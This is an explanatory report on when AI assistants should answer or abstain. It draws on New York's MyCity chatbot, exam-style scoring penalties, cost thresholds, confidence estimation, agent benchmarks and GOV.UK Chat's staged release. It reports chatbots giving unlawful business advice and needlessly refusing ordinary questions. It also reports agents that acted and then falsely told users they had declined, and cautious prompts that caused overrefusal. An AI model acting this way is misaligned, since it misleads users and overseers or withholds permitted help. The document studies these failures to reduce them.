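By January 2026 visitors also had to accept the chatbot's limitations before they could use it. A consent screen shows everyone the warning once and gives the city a record of agreement, though courts have not always treated disclaimers as settling who is responsible. It doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. None of the 18 studies tested a consent screen, but there is little reason to expect it to work much better than the same words elsewhere on the page.

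### Correcting answers and limiting topics

Fixing single answers removes errors one at a time. The city had a list to start from, since Adams said officials had passed "the whole story" to the technical team. On 4 April, six days after publication, Allen found that the chatbot still told shops they could refuse cash. The day before, an Associated Press reporter had tried new questions. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the chatbot suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten. Correcting the published errors would not have fixed these new ones, but it would have given the city a set of regression tests.

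Changing the model affects every answer at once. Matthew Fraser, then the city's chief technology officer, told a City Council hearing in September 2024 that the chatbot had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and had new safeguards, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). A stronger model should be less likely to infer permission to keep tips from text about reporting them. But it can't supply a rule on cash that is missing from its documents, unless it learned the rule in training.

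The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that officials had improved some answers and appeared to have limited the kinds of question the chatbot would take. By the end, it told visitors to ask only about New York City government. However, the city had expanded the chatbot's subject matter in March 2025 by adding material from 311, its general information service.

Limiting topics can prevent harm where a warning can't, because a user never sees an answer that the assistant doesn't give. But the new limit still allowed questions about vouchers and cash payments, two of the most damaging subjects, because both are New York City government matters. It might have been better to set the limit according to the consequences of an error, so that the chatbot answered questions about opening hours and forms but only linked to the official page when asked whether something was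 legal. Los Angeles had gone further in this direction. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city's chatbots used closely curated content and no language model. Such a chatbot can't make up a rule, though it can answer fewer questions.

### What the auditors found

The New York City Comptroller, whose office audits city agencies, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) on 30 December 2025. The report covers all of MyCity, the city's programme for putting services and benefits in one place online, with only a few pages on the chatbot.

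On those pages, over-abstention replaces bad legal advice as the main problem. The auditors found that the chatbot refused questions it should have answered, including ones about business licences, rubbish collection and cash assistance. It replied to these with "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which ran the chatbot, had reviewed 48 questions that deserved a response and found that 23 about government services went unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. Because OTI selected the 48 questions, they don't give a rate of over-abstention for all users, but they show that it occurred.

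The chatbot refused to answer the auditors' question about business waste, then answered it in detail when they asked again. It evidently had the information, so the fault was probably in the scope check or the search. Small changes in wording also affected the results. "Kid 5 year old" failed but "5 year old kid" worked, and writing "nyc" in lowercase could change the result. The auditors worried that this sensitivity would most affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

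OTI answered that the chatbot was over 95% accurate from week to week, with almost no hallucinations. The New York City Comptroller disputed the calculation. OTI had divided by the number of prompts recorded in one column of its reports, and dividing by the number of questions users asked gave an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. OTI's figure also left out answers that its reviewers had marked as having room for improvement. Its August report recorded no inconsistent responses, though the auditors had found some by asking the same question twice.

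The auditors and OTI disagreed similarly about feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, with 50 choosing thumbs down. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while OTI put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. Users who click are more likely to be annoyed, which the auditors' figure doesn't account for, and OTI's figure counts responses without feedback as if users had approved of them.

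The auditors recommended red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. OTI replied that it already did this. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, without enough detail to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. OTI may have tested more than it documented. But the chatbot went public that year and was soon misstating the law on tips, so either the test missed ordinary questions or somebody saw the failures and launched it anyway.

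The audit's largest figures cover MyCity as a whole, not the chatbot's accuracy. The programme cost more than $100 million over four years, through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. The auditors concluded that OTI had managed it poorly and that residents still couldn't apply for benefits through a single form. OTI rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. Building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000 according to The Markup, and more than that according to Entrepreneur. Either figure is roughly 0.6% of the programme's cost. Nobody has published a clear figure for running the chatbot.

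### The case for improving a live service

Adams argued for keeping the chatbot online because a city has to "put it into the real environment to iron out the kinks". This argument has some merit. Users ask things in ways that testers don't predict, and NIST also recommends evaluating systems in realistic conditions. OTI said in 2024 that the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers, and shutting it down would have deprived later users of that help. The chatbot also seems to have improved. Even by the auditors' figures, most of its answers in August 2025 were accurate, but without a comparable figure from 2024, the size of any improvement is unknown.

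However, the city could have found the errors of March 2024 without public users. Whether an employer may take tips and whether a shop must accept cash are obvious questions to ask a chatbot for business owners. Staff in the relevant city departments know the answers, and could have written a hundred such questions in a week and run each one ten times.

Learning from live use also depends on noticing the errors. The chatbot had a feedback form from early on, but journalists brought its failures to public attention, and the city's later reports still missed inconsistencies that outsiders found easily. By then the chatbot was receiving about 35 questions a day, so staff could have read every answer. Fraser told the council in 2024 that the city recorded questions and the accuracy of answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), so the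 city had the material for a proper check.

Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. A driver usually notices bad directions within minutes, but a landlord who turns away a tenant with a voucher on the chatbot's advice may not learn of the mistake until a complaint arrives, after the tenant has lost the apartment. The people harmed by such mistakes were often not the chatbot's users, so no disclaimer could have warned them.

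The city could have tested the chatbot with real users without opening it to everyone. A trial with a few hundred business owners who knew they were testing it, and with staff checking the answers, would have exposed many of the same faults. The British government later tested GOV.UK Chat in stages like this. More than two years after launch, New York's OTI told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

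### Removal

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a $12 billion budget gap and named the chatbot as a possible saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested the cut. The chatbot was no longer available by 4 February.

Withdrawing the chatbot was the only response by the city that was certain to stop the false answers. It also ended the correct ones, and business owners went back to searching the city's pages. It didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. The city replaced the chatbot with a notice, quoted by Futurism, that the beta test had ended. The notice directed visitors to NYC.gov and didn't mention wrong answers. The city couldn't easily have contacted earlier users because it had chosen not to collect identifying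 details, a sensible choice for privacy. But at any time after March 2024, it could have posted a list of the answers it knew to be wrong, with the correct rule beside each.

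## Tests of when a model should decline to answer

New York's chatbot told employers in 2024 that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and in 2025 it refused ordinary questions about business licences. A deployer can usually reduce wrong answers by accepting more unnecessary refusals, or the reverse, so it has to decide how likely an answer must be to be correct before the assistant gives it. People who set exams have faced much the same problem for decades, and their solution, a penalty for wrong answers, works for assistants too.

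### Why guessing pays on most tests

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains. To maximize its score, it should therefore always answer, even if it is guessing a birthday with one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps confabulation persist through the later stages of training, because developers use test scores to choose their data, their methods and the models they release.

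"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests from well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so a confident reply with made-up facts could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

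Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading, as two of OpenAI's smaller models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and hardly ever abstained, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, getting 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score had come mainly from declining to guess.

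Tests can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test-setter who wants models to answer only when p is above some threshold t can therefore set L = t/(1 − t).

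For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. The same model can now expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. (The 2025 version of the work prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip.)

The American SAT penalised wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should state the penalty, and that developers should apply this to mainstream tests instead of writing more specialised hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model may lose points by guessing too often or too rarely, whatever its underlying ability.

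A simple safeguard was tried on four leading models of the time to see how scoring affects a developer's choices. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

| Model | Correct without the safeguard | Correct with it | Wrong without the safeguard | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
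| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a point. For every model, the safeguard removed far more wrong answers than correct ones, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

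The argument identifies a pressure on developers, but they can resist it. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially even though accuracy has remained the main figure usually reported. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can always abstain. They also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be. A user asking about a lamp won't specify that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the deployer has to supply that information.

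### A threshold for a deployer

Test designers have to choose the penalty for a wrong answer somewhat arbitrarily, because they don't know where the model will be deployed or how much harm its errors will do there. But a deployer can estimate W, the loss from a wrong answer, and H, the loss from handing a question to a person.

If the assistant answers with a probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. Handing over costs H. Answering is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)W is less than H, which means when p is greater than 1 − H/W. With W = 100 and H = 5 in any currency, the threshold is 95%. (This is the exam rule again. A correct answer saves 5 and an error costs 95 more than a handover, so the penalty is 19 to 1, which is what t/(1 − t) gives for t = 0.95.)

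Suppose 1,000 questions arrive and fall into three groups, which the assistant answers with different accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy | Cost of answering them all | Cost of handing them all over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 98% | 14 errors, 1,400 | 3,500 |
| 200 | 85% | 30 errors, 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 errors, 5,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 90.6% | 94 errors, 9,400 | 5,000 |

Answering everything costs 9,400, nearly twice as much as sending every question to staff. With the 95% threshold, the assistant answers only the 700 easy questions, and the total falls to 1,400 + 1,000 + 500 = 2,900. The answer rate is then 70% and selective accuracy is 98%.

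Of the 300 questions that go to staff, the assistant would have answered 220 correctly, which is over-abstention by the usual definition. A good rule still allows some over-abstention. Loosening the threshold here would be a mistake, because recovering any of those 220 correct answers would also let through errors that do more harm than the handovers.

The rule works only if the confidence figures are right. If the assistant rates the middle group at 96% when its real accuracy is 85%, it answers those 200 questions as well, and the cost rises to 1,400 + 3,000 + 500 = 4,900, which is only 100 less than having no assistant. Underconfidence can be just as expensive. If the assistant rates its easy questions at 94%, every question goes to staff and the cost is 5,000.

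Calibration alone isn't enough. The confidence figure also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the assistant gave 95% confidence to all 900 questions in the first two groups, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because it would get 856 of them (95.1%) right. But it would still answer the whole middle group and cost the deployer 4,900.

Few organisations know W, the cost of a wrong answer, but a rough estimate will often do. In the example, the decisions stay the same for any W between about 34 and 249. Using different figures for different subjects matters more. The threshold drops to 75% for questions about opening hours if a wrong answer costs only 20. For questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer might cost 10,000, it is 99.95%, so in practice the assistant should not answer them.

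H includes the customer's wait as well as staff time, so it rises at night when nobody is there to take over. It also rises when staff make mistakes. If they get 2% of these questions wrong, H goes from 5 to 7 (5 plus 2% of 100), and the threshold falls to 93%.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one, but this has worked badly on difficult material. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Kalai and colleagues noted that most models had calibration errors above 70%, at a time when none scored more than 30%. The models were usually confident in answers that were wrong. Newer models may well do better, and most customers ask easier questions. But even a good calibration score can mislead, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

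A deployer can also put the threshold in the prompt instead of using a numeric confidence score. Kalai and colleagues did roughly this when they told four models how much credit abstaining would earn. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. At the settings where a model should answer only when it is more than 75% or 90% confident, all four scored worse than if they had abstained from every question, which means that fewer than 75% or 90% of their answers, respectively, were right. An instruction to answer only when 95% sure is therefore worth including, but the deployer should not assume that the resulting answers are 95% accurate.

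Agreement between repeated samples gives another estimate. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can work because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer tends to give arbitrary answers that contradict each other across attempts. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai are an example. If the shop's assistant gives 14 days, 60 days and 21 days for the same lamp, it should hand over.

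The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In the two-answer experiment above, about 87% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave were correct, and only about 63% of Claude Opus 4.5's, so agreement between two answers fell well short of guaranteeing 95% accuracy. Documents make consistent errors more likely, because an assistant that reads last year's returns page will give 45 days however often somebody asks. In New York, ten journalists asked about housing vouchers and all got the same wrong answer. Sampling also multiplies the cost of each reply. If the software always picks the model's most probable words, the samples will match whether or not the answer is right.

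Internal probes read the model's activity before it produces any text. Nguyen and colleagues compared how strongly each model leaned towards an answer with how strongly it leaned towards a phrase such as "don't know". Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time on average, with results ranging from 64% to 91%, against 50% for chance. They then trained a small add-on that read the relevant components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning did, and cut wrongful abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

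These are good results for a lightweight add-on, but most deployers rent their models and can't use it. Such a probe detects questions that the model can't answer from the information it has. The outdated returns page contains a clear answer, so there is no reason to expect the probe to flag a question about returns.

The last common estimate is retrieval support, which uses groundedness as the confidence score. Software can count the words a statement shares with a retrieved passage, or use a second model to judge whether the passage implies the statement. Either way, the score can catch the furniture shop's invented figure of 60 days, but it misses the outdated figure of 45 days because a retrieved passage supports it.

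All of these signals can fail when documents are outdated or conflicting, so a deployer could combine several of them and still miss an error.

### An instruction against a separate gate

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compares two ways of making a model abstain: an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and a gate that blocks weakly supported answers.

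The gate averages three measurements, each from 0 to 1, and blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. The first is the share of three answers to the same question that agree. The second is how similar the answer remains when the question is rephrased. The third is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied documents.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions in five groups of ten. In one group, the documents provided answered the question. In another, they didn't, or there were no documents. In the other three, two sources contradicted each other, the documents covered the right topic but lacked the answer, or an unanswerable question came with a demand for a confident reply. Hintsanen put all 50 questions to three OpenAI models under each of four conditions. The table gives the share of questions on which the models gave an answer they shouldn't have.

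| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The gate did worst on questions with contradictory sources. With the two GPT-4o models, it let through answers to seven of the ten. The models had kept to one source, so their answers were consistent, survived rephrasing and used words from the documents. Even the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) average 0.46, just enough to pass.

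The instruction handled contradictions much better than the gate, but it led each GPT-4o model to abstain on one of the ten questions it could have answered. The gate blocked none of them. Ten questions are too few to give a useful rate, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. The results don't really support this for the two GPT-4o models, because hallucination was already zero with the instruction alone and adding the gate changed nothing. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate caught one more error in 50, a small gain for a system that needs about 22 model calls per question.

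A second test is more favourable to the gate. When Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no documents, GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62, and the gate blocked all 100. So a gate can protect a deployer whose model doesn't follow instructions reliably. In this case, however, a deployer could get the same result with a much simpler rule that stops the assistant from answering when the search returns nothing.

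The experiment is small, its questions are artificial and its models are old. Current models follow instructions better, which probably strengthens the case for starting with a clear instruction and adding outside checks for the errors that remain. As one such check, Hintsanen suggests looking for contradictions among the documents before the model answers. For the furniture shop, this could catch the error if the search returned both the 45-day page and the 30-day page, but not if it returned only the old page.

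### Agents that should have stopped

Many assistants can now answer questions and also use software tools to cancel orders, issue refunds and change bookings. Developers call these systems agents. Abstaining is harder for an agent because the reason to stop may appear halfway through the job, after the agent has done something irreversible.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents decline when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the job. The other task differs in a single detail that makes the job wrong or unsafe, such as missing information, a broken tool or two records that disagree, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent passes only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can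 expect no more than 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

Two models with the same overall score could behave differently. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 59.4%, but Claude declined correctly 79.0% of the time, compared with 65.4% for Gemini, and completed fewer of the tasks it should have done. Under the cost rule, a deployer might prefer Claude if errors are serious, or Gemini if errors are minor and staff are busy.

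Contradictory evidence was again the hardest kind of case, with an average pass rate of 28%, and a missing tool was the easiest, at 67%. When the reason to stop appeared during the job, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already given the agent the relevant information. The agents therefore needed to improve at acting on what they found more than at searching.

The models also declined correctly about as often on tasks that would change something (58.5%) as on tasks that only required a report (61.8%). The cost rule sets a much higher threshold before an irreversible action, because W is much larger. The models didn't make that adjustment, so the deployer has to, for example by having the software require the customer's confirmation before any refund or cancellation.

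In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had declined. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three attempted a $5 million bank transfer they should have refused, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would count some of these failures as successful abstentions, so the weekly check has to include the record of what the software did.

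The exact figures warrant caution because software generated the tasks, each model tried each task once, and another model judged the replies. However, human reviewers rated 94 to 98% of a sample of the tasks as well designed. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available, but upgrading doesn't guarantee better abstention. Across successive releases, the Claude and Gemini models became better at declining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at declining.

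A deployer can easily copy the paired design, even for an assistant that only answers questions. The shop's team could ask about the sale lamp twice, once with the passage on sale items in the document store and once without it. The assistant passes if it answers 14 days the first time and abstains the second. Fifty pairs like this would reveal a habit of guessing or a habit of refusing, either of which a good average score could mask.

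### When a cautious prompt goes too far

The obvious response to an error is to tell the assistant to be more careful. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) measured how an instruction to put caution first affected three models on 51 task pairs from AgentAbstain. In the versions of the tasks used here, the agent should have done the job, but the material it read contained a false warning.

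Gemini 3 Flash wrongly withheld answers on 9.8% of the tasks with the ordinary prompt and 86.3% with the cautious prompt. The rate rose from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of ordinary tasks, those without a false warning, under either prompt. A team that tested the new prompt only on these tasks would have seen no harm. With GPT-5.4, the team would have seen some sign of harm, since completion of ordinary tasks fell from 88% to 71%.

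A general call for caution doesn't set a threshold for stopping. It gives the model no way to weigh a doubtful reason for stopping against the harm of not helping, so almost any alarming sentence can be enough to stop it. A more specific instruction worked better on a subset of 15 tasks, where Xiao told the models to check a warning against an authoritative record before acting on it and labelled which sources deserved trust. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro then completed all 15, up from 13% and 27% under the cautious prompt, and GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 73%. A real deployer would have to produce those labels itself, which is hard if nobody knows who is responsible for each page.

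Unnecessary caution costs less per question than an error, but it can affect many more questions. In the earlier example, an easy question costs 2 on average if the assistant answers it and 5 if staff do. If a cautious prompt sent all 700 easy questions to staff, the deployer would spend an extra 2,100, as much as 21 wrong answers cost. Customers who keep hearing that the assistant can't help may also stop using it, or rephrase the question until it answers.

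A deployer that tightens its prompt should rerun its answerable questions as well as the ones that prompted the change. The test set should include pages with warnings that don't apply to the question, such as a returns page with a recall notice for a different lamp from the one the customer is asking about.

### How current models score

The newest models do much better on general knowledge than the ones in most of these experiments. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both a model's knowledge and whether it recognises gaps in that knowledge. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and publishes running results. On its *All evaluations* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate,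 at 4%.

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. It is a very small model and can't store much knowledge compared with the others, so it must achieve this rate largely by abstaining. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless the answer rate is reported with it.

A model's hallucination rate also depends on how the tester calculates it. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers made up 21% of all the questions, 25% of the questions it didn't get right and 57% of the answers it gave. All three figures are correct, and a vendor could call any of them a hallucination rate. The last is the closest to what a customer experiences, because it is the chance that an answer on the screen is wrong.

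Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. It sets a penalty of 1 for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. A deployer with a 95% confidence threshold needs a penalty of 19, which could well put a different model first.

Vendors' published figures can change quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% about two hours later. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI continued to change the metric afterward. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made corrections so that the numbers gave its best estimate of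 performance. The corrections may have been justified, but they took the old model's rate from about three times the new model's to nearly five times, so a deployer that copies such a number into a risk assessment should note its date and definition.

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time when asked repeatedly. The top score is 92.4%, so even the best model gets about one easy question in 13 wrong at least some of the time. Deployers are most likely to let an assistant answer easy questions without any check.

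None of these tests covers a particular shop's returns or a particular bank's fees, so the deployer still has to measure its own assistant. It can have staff mark the answers to 300 questions that the assistant rated above its confidence threshold. If the threshold is 95%, eight or fewer errors would be reasonable evidence that the real accuracy is above 95%. A group of answers that is really 98% accurate would pass about 85% of the time. The 85% accurate group from the cost example would produce around 45 errors and fail, whatever confidence the model had assigned to it.

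## GOV.UK Chat: building and testing a government assistant

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built a first prototype in July 2023 and released the assistant to everyone with the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026. GDS began with its own colleagues and admitted more people at each stage, whereas New York had opened its business chatbot to the public straight away. GDS also published many of its results, so outsiders can judge how far the evidence justified each step.

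### From a dozen testers to the public

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2024) describes five short phases of testing in 2023. The first three were internal, and colleagues from across government spent part of that time trying to make the system give responses it shouldn't. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase. That went well, so GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth.

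Of the 157 users who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts had graded a sample of the answers, and GDS concluded that they weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. GDS also found a few confabulations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

GDS spent much of the next year on accuracy. In *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024), it reported steady improvement in its own evaluations and announced a larger trial. From 7 November 2024, selected business pages linked to the assistant, which accepted only business questions, and GDS admitted people from a waiting list. GDS's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024), expected some wrong answers. It said the trial would help prepare the tool for larger tests, which would inform any decision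 on a wider release.

The second pilot ran in the app in October 2025. By then GDS had replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude and changed how the assistant handled unclear questions. The pilot allowed for up to 2,000 testers over four weeks, and 641 took part. In December, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) announced that the findings of the two pilots justified a public release.

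On 26 March 2026 GDS soft-launched the assistant, making it available to all users of the app without announcing it. This let the team watch people who hadn't volunteered for a trial use it while numbers were still small. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the full launch on 14 May, and performance had stayed at the level of the recent pilot. At about 300 questions a day, a small team could read a good share of them.

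Staged release worked here much as NIST intends, and GDS published results at each stage. But it did not publish a minimum accuracy that the assistant had to reach before the next stage, which NIST calls for in its action on setting performance levels in advance. In January 2024, GDS said that answers fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK, without giving a figure. It later reported 90% accuracy, but outsiders can't tell whether that was above a minimum set beforehand or simply seemed good enough at the time.

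Since May, GDS has kept the "experimental" label and continued to change the design. It planned to start testing a version for the GOV.UK website later in 2026. It is also exploring whether the assistant could carry out simple transactions, which would make some errors much harder to undo.

### How the system answers a question

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS leaves most of them out of the assistant's search index. Software removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remained in October 2025, according to the official transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, while the launch announcements gave the figure as 80,000. The software then splits the pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages and keeps each passage's headings with it. This helps prevent the fault that separated "Sale items" from the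 furniture shop's 14-day limit. When a department publishes or changes a page, the new version goes to the search index automatically. This keeps old copies out of the index, but the information will still be out of date if the department forgets to update the page.

Each incoming question passes through two checks. One rejects the question if it finds patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers or card numbers. In the other, a language model looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick an assistant into producing something it shouldn't.

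Retrieval matches passages to the question by meaning, so the user doesn't need to know the official term for a benefit or form. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2026) explains that a second step reorders the results using weights for each type of document. GDS set the weights with its content specialists so that current and relevant guidance would come first.

A language model also sorts questions by intent, a step called question routing. It separates greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer, then picks a response from a fixed set that includes a clarifying question. GDS added this option after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because they phrased questions in ways that the assistant couldn't answer with confidence. A clarifying question is often better than a guess or an abstention, and it takes the user only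 a few seconds. But it works only if the model detects that the user's question is missing something.

The main model then drafts an answer, under instructions to use only the retrieved guidance and to cite the passages it used. GDS also avoids made-up links by having the model cite supplied passages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the assistant answers that part and points to the nearest relevant page.

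Another model call checks the finished draft before the user sees it. The team's technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, lists examples of what the check covers: personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. A design record, *Output guardrails* (July 2024), explains that the team added the check after red-teaming exposed problems it didn't think better instructions could solve. The team considered a separate call for each rule, which would show more clearly which rule an answer had broken. It chose one call for all the rules because that was faster and cheaper, though a long, complicated prompt is more likely to fail.

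The documentation says the last check looks for categories of unsuitable content, and DSIT also lists tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The check does not compare each statement with its source, so a clear, polite answer that gets a tax rule wrong could pass. GDS therefore depends more on retrieval, instructions and testing than on this check to keep answers accurate.

The same check can block useful answers, a concern listed in the 2024 record. Ruby Flanagan of the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The assistant declined twice. On the third attempt, it displayed a message that the answer hadn't met its guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading, or amount to professional advice. Flanagan rephrased the question as suggested, and the assistant refused again.

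If the draft passes, it appears with links under the heading "Check this answer" to the pages that the model used.

### Why the answer appears all at once

Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. GDS had 144 people try answers at four speeds and in three response modes, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated a faster reply.

Streaming answers, as most consumer chatbots do, would shorten the apparent wait by showing the first words while the model generates the rest. But GDS checks finished answers, so if a streamed answer went wrong in its fourth sentence, the user would already have read the first three. Deleting them from the screen would be confusing and might come too late.

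Checking each sentence before it appears would solve part of the problem, since a single sentence is enough to reveal a phone number or a political remark. Misleading answers are harder to catch this way. For example, "You don't need to repay it" would be wrong for many readers unless the next sentence limited it to people below a certain income, and a check on the first sentence alone can't determine whether that limit will follow. Holding the text back by a few sentences would help, but it would also reduce the time saved.

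The Government Digital Service (GDS) report *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the main source for the pilot results, says that users liked streaming but that streaming would require substantial work on the guardrails. GDS ranked accuracy above speed, so users continued to wait for the complete answer.

### Six criteria and who applied them

GDS judged its assistant on six criteria. The last column of the table below shows how an answer could fail each one if a pensioner asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. People with a total taxable income above £35,000 must repay this heating benefit.

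| Criterion | What GDS looked for | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content | Adds a rule that the model learned in training |
| Relevance and answer rate | It addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Explains how to claim the payment |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | Puts the limit at £50,000 |
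| Factual completeness | It includes all the necessary details | Leaves out that other income counts |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Changes from no to yes when asked again |
| Reputational safety | The risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low | Gives an opinion on the policy |

Each change to the system had to improve at least one of these criteria without making another worse. This rule stops a team from raising accuracy just by making the assistant refuse more. However, all the factual criteria use GOV.UK as the standard, so an answer that repeats an error from a GOV.UK page will still get full marks.

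Experts at HMRC, the tax authority, scored answers as the team developed the system, and content designers wrote example answers for comparison. For routine tests, GDS used a language model to score answers on measures including factual precision and factual recall. Precision is usually the share of an answer's facts that are right, and recall is the share of the needed facts that the answer includes. An answer that states one true rule but omits its exception has perfect precision and poor recall, so a team that tracked only precision would miss the omission.

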